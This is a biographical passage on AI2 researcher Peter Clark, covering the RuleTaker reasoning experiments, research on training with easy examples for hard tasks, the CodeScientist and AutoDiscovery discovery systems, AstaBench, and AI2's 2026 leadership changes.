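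In 2019 Aristo scored 64.3% on the Challenge Set, slightly below the 64.6% of its RoBERTa solver alone. Leading models have since come close to a perfect score. OpenAI reported 96.3% for GPT-4 in March 2023, which leaves too little room to separate the best models. Researchers still test smaller and open models on the set, as in *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026), which includes a machine translation of it into Italian.

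### RuleTaker

After the Regents result, AI2 turned the Aristo team towards machine reasoning. The exams had not shown how much the program reasoned, if at all, because the relevant facts, or even the answers, might have been in the language model's training text. RuleTaker removed that uncertainty by putting all the necessary knowledge into the question.

In *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language* (2020), Clark and two others who had worked on Aristo, Oyvind Tafjord and Kyle Richardson, gave a model facts and rules in English and asked it whether a statement followed from them. The model was a transformer, the type of neural network that BERT and RoBERTa use. In one example, Bob is big, big people are rough, and rough people are green. The model should judge "Bob is green" to be true, which takes two steps of inference. If a statement can't be proved from the facts and rules, the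 model should judge it to be false.

This work returned to the aim of Clark's earlier knowledge bases, but without requiring anyone to write in logic. To make the training data, a program generated small random sets of facts and rules, and a conventional reasoner worked out everything that followed from them. Templates then turned the results into English. The team trained RoBERTa on examples that needed up to a fixed number of reasoning steps, then tested it on examples that needed more. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

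| Steps needed | Trained on up to 1 step | Trained on up to 2 steps | Trained on up to 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.0 | 98.8 | 98.5 |
| 2 | 36.8 | 98.8 | 98.8 |
| 3 | 23.1 | 71.1 | 98.5 |
| 4 | 11.4 | 43.4 | 98.8 |
| 5 | 12.3 | 37.2 | 97.6 |

Models trained only on short chains failed on longer ones, often scoring below the 50% expected from guessing. They tended to label a statement false when its proof was too long for them, and the correct answer to most long-chain questions was "true". The model trained on chains of up to three steps did far better, and its accuracy barely dropped at five.

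Results on other tests were more mixed. When Clark and colleagues removed a sentence that a proof depended on, the model changed its answer from true to false only 81% of the time, whereas a formal reasoner would always change it. On rules that crowdworkers had reworded into more natural English, the best model scored 66.6%, which rose to 98.8% after training on similar rewordings.

In his résumé, Clark calls RuleTaker the first system to show that language models were capable of "general logical reasoning". The paper claims only to present the first demonstration that a model can learn this kind of rule-following in English, and it leaves open whether the model is "actually 'reasoning'".

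Later work supports the narrower claim. In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) trained BERT on similar but simpler logic problems, generated in two ways. They either picked the facts and rules at random and then worked out which statements were true, or decided which statements were true and then picked facts and rules to fit. The logic is identical, so a model that had learned it should do equally well on both kinds of problem.

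BERT did not. After training on problems from the first method, it correctly answered 95.5% of six-step problems from that method but only 57.3% of those from the second. Training it on both gave high scores on both, but a small change to the second method lowered its accuracy on six-step problems to 55.2%.

Zhang and colleagues attribute this to statistical shortcuts. For example, the more rules a problem contains, the more likely it is that a given statement follows from them, so a model can do better than chance by counting rules. That clue can be removed, but there are too many others to remove them all. They also set BERT's parameters by hand so that it solved every problem, which shows that the network was large enough for the task.

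RuleTaker showed a hint of the same weakness. On the largest of four hand-written rule sets about electrical circuits, the model trained on up to five reasoning steps scored 76.7%, while the one trained on a single step scored 97.5%. Clark and colleagues traced most of the errors to a type of question that was very rare in the training data. Zhang and colleagues tested a smaller model than RuleTaker's, and neither result shows what later, far larger models can do. But high accuracy on randomly generated problems is weak evidence of general reasoning when the training problems come from the same generator.

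*ProofWriter*, which Clark published in 2021 with Tafjord and Bhavana Dalvi Mishra, another member of the Aristo team, also generates a proof for each answer, so a person can check the steps as well as the conclusion. EntailmentBank is a dataset of such explanations for science questions, structured as trees that show how known facts combine to support an answer. BeliefBank adds a memory of a language model's previous answers, so that the system can find answers that contradict each other and revise them.

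### Training on easy questions to answer hard ones

All these systems learned from examples with known answers. For advanced science, such examples are expensive and often wrong, because few people can label them reliably. This is an instance of what AI safety researchers call scalable oversight, the problem of training a system well on tasks whose results people struggle to check.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, asked how much a model loses if it learns only from easy examples. Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal, of the University of North Carolina, wrote the paper with Clark and Sarah Wiegreffe of AI2. They measured the "supervision gap recovered":

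(Easy − Unsupervised) / (Hard − Unsupervised)

Each term is the model's accuracy on hard questions after learning from easy examples, hard examples or none. If a model scores 50% with no examples, 60% with hard ones and 58% with easy ones, the easy examples have recovered eight points of the ten-point gap, or 80%.

In their main experiments the figure was between 70% and 100%. They gave Llama 2, an open language model from Meta, eight or ten worked examples in the prompt. The questions came from ARC and three other sets, covering school and university science, mathematics and general knowledge. Easy examples could even be the better choice when hard ones contained more errors. In one test, easy examples became better once 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard ones were wrong.

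Hase and colleagues suggest that the examples, whatever their difficulty, draw out knowledge the model already has rather than teach it new skills. If so, people might supervise a model on problems beyond their own ability by giving it simpler problems they can check. But the benefit shrank as the difference in difficulty grew. On university science questions, grade 8 examples recovered 74% of the gap and grade 3 examples 57%. The experiments also needed hard questions with known answers, so they could not test problems that nobody has solved. And the models may have seen some of the test questions in their original training.

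A later test was less encouraging. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) ranked questions by how thousands of language models had performed on them. They split each of six datasets into ten levels of difficulty, trained models on one level and tested them on the others. Gains were largest at neighbouring levels and shrank as the gap in difficulty grew, and models sometimes performed worse than before training.

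The two studies measure difficulty differently. Kordi and colleagues found that the questions people consider hard are often not the ones models get wrong, and argue that earlier work therefore overestimated how well training on easy questions carries over to hard ones. But difficulty for people matters most for oversight, because oversight is a problem when people cannot supply reliable labels. Kordi and colleagues also compared each model's score with its score before training, not with the score of a model trained on hard questions, so they did not measure how much of the supervision gap training on easy questions recovers.

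The training method may also matter. Kordi and colleagues used ordinary fine-tuning, which adjusts a model to reproduce the correct answers. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026), this was the only method that did not improve results on hard problems after training on easy ones. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, did best. But *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) reports that even models trained with reinforcement learning failed to apply what they had learned from easier problems to harder ones.

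## Leading AI2, research on scientific discovery, and public recognition (2022-2026)

### The first interim term

Oren Etzioni stepped down as AI2's chief executive at the end of September 2022. Clark then ran the institute until Ali Farhadi, a computer vision specialist who had led machine learning work at Apple, took over in July 2023. Clark remained senior research director throughout. OpenAI released ChatGPT two months into his term, and Clark writes in his résumé that he steered more than 200 people through a change of leadership and "the start of the ChatGPT revolution".

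He also says he initiated AI2's work on OLMo, a family of open language models. Many developers who call a model open release only its weights, the numbers the network has learned. AI2 also releases the training data, the code and copies of the model saved during training, so that outsiders can study how its behavior developed.

The dates fit Clark's claim. AI2 announced OLMo in May 2023, while he was in charge, and released the first models in February 2024, under Farhadi. But GeekWire's 2026 coverage of the institute names Hanna Hajishirzi as a co-lead of the project and does not mention any role for Clark in starting it. The claim therefore rests on his own account and the timing.

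### From exam questions to experiments

Clark's research was also shifting toward agents, which here means language models that can act, for instance by running a program, and use the result to decide what to do next. AI2 describes the Aristo team, now 15 people, as building agents that reason, explain themselves and improve over time, particularly for scientific discovery.

In *Self-Refine* (2023), Aman Madaan, Clark and colleagues had a model write an answer, criticise it and then rewrite it, with no further training. This improved results by about 20 percentage points on average across seven tasks.

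Research also involves routine work, such as getting another group's code to run. SUPER, a benchmark that Clark and others at AI2 published in 2024, tests whether an AI agent can set up and run an experiment using the code from a published paper. The best model at the time, GPT-4o, solved only 16.3% of the full tasks.

### CodeScientist

A year later Clark's group tried to automate most of the research process. Peter Jansen, of the University of Arizona and AI2, led the work with Clark, Bodhisattwa Majumder, Daniel Weld and five others. Jansen, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) describe the system in *CodeScientist*. It works roughly like this:

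1. People supply a collection of research papers and a library of short, working pieces of code for common jobs, such as sending a prompt to a language model or running a text-based game.
2. A language model proposes experiments by combining and altering ideas from the papers. Jansen and colleagues call this a genetic search because, as in breeding, new candidates come from mixing and mutating old ones.
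3. A person reads the proposals, picks the ones worth running and can add brief comments.
4. The system turns each chosen idea into a plan and writes a program for it, borrowing from the code library. It runs the program, reads the errors and output, and makes corrections, starting with a small pilot.
5. It writes up the results. It also repeats each experiment several times and checks whether the runs agree.

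The group ran hundreds of experiments about AI agents and virtual environments, and the system returned 19 candidate discoveries. Outside researchers reviewed these as they would conference papers, and the group inspected the code and tried to replicate the results. Six were judged at least minimally sound and incrementally new. One was that a language model's stated confidence in its predictions about a text game is only weakly related to whether they are right.

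Thirteen failures out of 19 is a strong reason to check the code, since a reviewer who reads only the paper may miss mistakes that don't appear in the write-up. The other six met the low bar of being "incrementally new", which describes a modest workshop paper more than a breakthrough.

In his résumé, Clark presents CodeScientist as a system for "autonomous scientific discovery". The term in the paper's subtitle, "semi-automated", is more accurate, because people chose the papers, wrote the code library, selected the ideas and judged the results. The experiments also ran entirely on computers, so the system could retry a failed attempt cheaply and within minutes, which a chemist or a doctor could not do.

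### AutoDiscovery and the choice of questions

CodeScientist relied on a person to decide which ideas were interesting. In *Open-ended Scientific Discovery via Bayesian Surprise* (2025), Dhruv Agarwal, Majumder, Clark and colleagues tried to automate that judgment. Their system receives a dataset but no research question. It proposes a hypothesis, asks a language model how likely the hypothesis is to be true, writes code to test it on the data, and then asks the model again in light of the results. A large change in the model's estimate counts as a surprise, and the system searches more near hypotheses that produced one.

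A simplified version of the measure treats the belief as a single probability, p before the test and q after it:

surprise = q log₂(q/p) + (1 − q) log₂[(1 − q)/(1 − p)]

If the model goes from 20% to 80%, the surprise is 1.2 bits. If it goes from 80% to 90%, the surprise is only 0.05 bits, because the test mostly confirmed what the model already believed. (The actual method asks the model many times and works with a spread of probabilities.)

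On 21 datasets from fields including biology and economics, the system found 5–29% more results that counted as surprising for the model than competing methods did with the same budget. Human experts found about two-thirds of its discoveries surprising.

However, a surprising result can be false, for example because a column in the data was mislabelled. False results can also pass significance tests by chance. Clark and Niblett encountered this problem in 1989, when CN2 searched so many rules that some passed even a strict test. If a system tests 500 false hypotheses at the usual 5% level, about 25 will look significant. Scientists who use such a tool need to confirm its findings on new data.

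AI2 made the system available to researchers in February 2026 under the name AutoDiscovery. In August, AI2 announced that it was expanding a partnership with the Providence Swedish Cancer Institute in which AutoDiscovery had already been used.

### Asta and AstaBench

AutoDiscovery belongs to Asta, AI2's set of AI agents for scientific research. Clark has co-led Asta since 2024, with a team of 40. According to his résumé, it covers every stage of research, from reading the literature to reporting the results.

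Asta is a collection of tools, and scientists decide when to use each one. The literature tool interprets a request, checks whether the papers it has found answer it, and searches again if they don't. A second tool, DataVoyager, analyses data. According to AI2's newsletter, since August 2026 scientists have been able to open an AutoDiscovery hypothesis in DataVoyager with one click, with the data and results already loaded. In October AI2 released AstaBrief, a fairly small open model that writes reports with citations.

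In August 2025, AI2 published AstaBench, a test suite for agents of this kind. Clark calls it the first comprehensive benchmark to cover all stages of discovery. It has more than 2,400 problems in four areas: understanding the literature, writing and running code, analysing data, and carrying out research from start to finish. Many of the problems come from real users' requests to Asta. The suite reports each agent's running cost alongside its score, since an agent can often gain a few points by spending more on repeated attempts at the same problem.

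At the launch, AI2 compared 57 agents. Its Asta v0 scored highest, at 53%, roughly ten points ahead of a general-purpose agent that used GPT-5. AI2 had designed both the test and the winning agent, although anyone can rerun the test. AI2 concluded that AI was still far from solving the problem of research assistance.

On the end-to-end tasks, an agent can get most steps right and still rarely complete a whole project. If a project has ten independent steps and the agent has a 70% chance of getting each one right, it completes the project only 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, of the time.

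These scores are for 2025 models. In April 2026, AI2 added GPT-5.5 and other new models and listed the UK's AI Security Institute among the suite's users, according to keepmovingforward.pages.dev, a feed that summarises AI2's posts. AI2 also reported that month that, in the simulated environments ScienceWorld and DiscoveryWorld, even very strong agents struggled with problems that human scientists solve routinely.

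### The change of leadership in 2026

On 12 March 2026 AI2 told its staff that Farhadi was leaving and that Clark would again become interim chief executive while the board looked for a permanent one. The board's chair, Bill Hilf, told GeekWire that he and Farhadi had discussed the move for about six months. Farhadi wanted to work on AI at the largest scale, where companies spend billions of dollars a year on computing. Hilf said it was "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit", and that the board had to ask whether keeping pace was the best use of donated money.

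Later that month GeekWire reported that Microsoft was hiring Farhadi for its Superintelligence team, along with three others:

- Hanna Hajishirzi, co-lead of OLMo
- Ranjay Krishna, who had led the development of Molmo, AI2's models for images and text
- Sophie Lebrecht, AI2's chief operating officer

AI2 thus lost leaders of both its main model families within weeks. Clark responded that a "broad, experienced team" could carry the work forward.

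GeekWire's unnamed sources also attributed the departures to a change in AI2's funding. AI2's main backer is now the Fund for Science and Technology, a $3.1 billion foundation that Paul Allen had provided for. The sources said the fund was replacing its general annual grant to AI2 with proposal-based funding and would probably favour practical uses of AI over building open models. A spokesperson for the fund replied that AI2's work and mission were unchanged and that the fund was still developing its strategy.

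The two explanations are compatible. Hilf described a financial decision that the board still had to weigh, while the sources suggest that the largest donor was already leaning towards one option. Both agreed that AI2's 2026 programmes were fully funded, so the shift would mainly affect later years.

AI2 is still building models. It has a five-year, $152 million award from the US National Science Foundation and the chipmaker Nvidia to build open AI for science, and it switched on a new computing cluster for this work in May 2026. Noah Smith, another senior research director, leads the project. Iz Beltagy, a member of the original OLMo team, has returned to lead research on the models.

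AI2's *Open by design* (2026) also offers an answer to the problem of scale. The institute estimates that exploratory work can take up to 82% of the effort of training a model. Companies usually keep that work private, so others have to repeat it. If AI2 publishes it, it helps many laboratories. That is a good reason to fund open research, but it doesn't make AI2's models competitive with the largest ones. Nathan Lambert, who worked on OLMo and left in June, wrote in Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2* that the work was influential "despite obviously being far from the frontier in performance".

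The evidence from AI2's releases since then is mixed. In October it published software for training large models efficiently. On 30 November it released Olmicro, five small models of 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, which let researchers compare how abilities develop at different sizes. Olmicro is the kind of project that a nonprofit can take on but a company has little reason to publish.

Clark still appears to be interim chief executive. AI Engineer's *Allen Institute for AI (Ai2); Interconnects.ai* (2026), a profile last checked on 27 August, lists him with that title, and AI2's news headlines through November mention no permanent appointment. Hilf had warned that the search might be hard because the board wanted one person with scientific depth, experience running a nonprofit and a passion for open science.

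### Public statements on AI

Clark made his fullest public comments on the dangers of AI in 2016, when the journalist Todd Bishop interviewed him at a charity event in Seattle. He complained of "scare-mongering" about evil robots about to take over, and told Bishop (2016) that machines could do only "fairly basic pattern recognition". Asked which film came closest to the future, he suggested *Her*, in which a man falls in love with an AI assistant, but thought the assistant's near-human intelligence might be hundreds of years away.

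His reasoning came from his own work on knowledge bases. He explained that Apple's assistant Siri could help with restaurants because somebody had painstakingly built a model of eating at a restaurant, including the need to book a table in advance. General intelligence would need hundreds or thousands of such models, and nobody had a general way for a computer to acquire them automatically.

That last point was fair in 2016, but it soon stopped being true. Language models picked up a great deal of such knowledge from text, and within three years Aristo was using them to score above 90% on a school science exam. This removed the main support for the forecast of hundreds of years, which had depended on hand-built models.

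When Clark dismissed evil robots, he was objecting to the *Terminator* idea of machines with bad intentions. In the published interview he does not discuss misuse by people, accidents with capable systems, or regulation, so his remark is not evidence of his views on those subjects. It is also ten years old and may not reflect his current views.

Clark has been consistent about the purpose of AI research. In 2016 he listed safer driving, medical discoveries, personalised medicine and better access to information as benefits that the scare stories left out, and said that AI2 believed strongly in "AI for the common good". In March 2026 he described the institute's mission as "advancing AI research and engineering for the common good" and turning its open breakthroughs into practical results. Neither statement GeekWire quoted that month includes a position on the risks of AI.

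AI2 led its May 2026 newsletter with "What's next for Ai2: A conversation with Interim CEO Peter Clark", according to its *Newsletter archive*. The conversation covers the institute's situation, direction and commitment to open science.

The institute has since made a fuller case for openness in unsigned posts, which set out its policy under Clark but are not his personal statements. *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026) argues that open models give organisations more choice and make them less dependent on any single provider. The Olmicro announcement adds the safety argument that outside researchers have used AI2's open releases to find unintended behaviour and gaps in medical knowledge that a closed system would have hidden. It does not address the worry that people can adapt an open model for harmful purposes.

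### Awards and professional standing

Clark has been a Senior Member of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) since 2014. This grade is below AAAI Fellow, an honour for researchers with a long record of major contributions. The two are easy to confuse because Clark's website lists his AAAI membership beside his fellowship from Boeing, where he was an Associate Technical Fellow. Neither his website nor his 2025 résumé lists an AAAI fellowship, though the résumé would not show a later election.

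He counts five best-paper awards:

| Year | Venue | Paper |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | AAAI | *Building Concept Representations from Reusable Components* |
| 2012 | Workshop on automatic knowledge base construction (AKBC) | *Constructing a Textual KB from a Biology TextBook* |
| 2014 | EMNLP | *Modeling Biological Processes for Reading Comprehension* |
| 2023 | EMNLP | Not named in the résumé |
| 2024 | EMNLP | *SUPER* |

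EMNLP is a leading conference on language processing. The 2014 paper, which Clark wrote with Jonathan Berant, Christopher Manning and others, connects his earlier and later work. Its program reads a paragraph about a biological process, builds a small knowledge base of the events and how they affect one another, and queries it to answer questions.

Clark's résumé dates the AKBC award to 2014 in its list of honours but attaches it to a 2012 paper in its list of publications. His website credits him with five best-paper awards, three of them from EMNLP, while AI2's profile of him mentions four, two of them from EMNLP. The profile may be older, but the 2023 award is the least certain of the five because the résumé doesn't name the winning paper.
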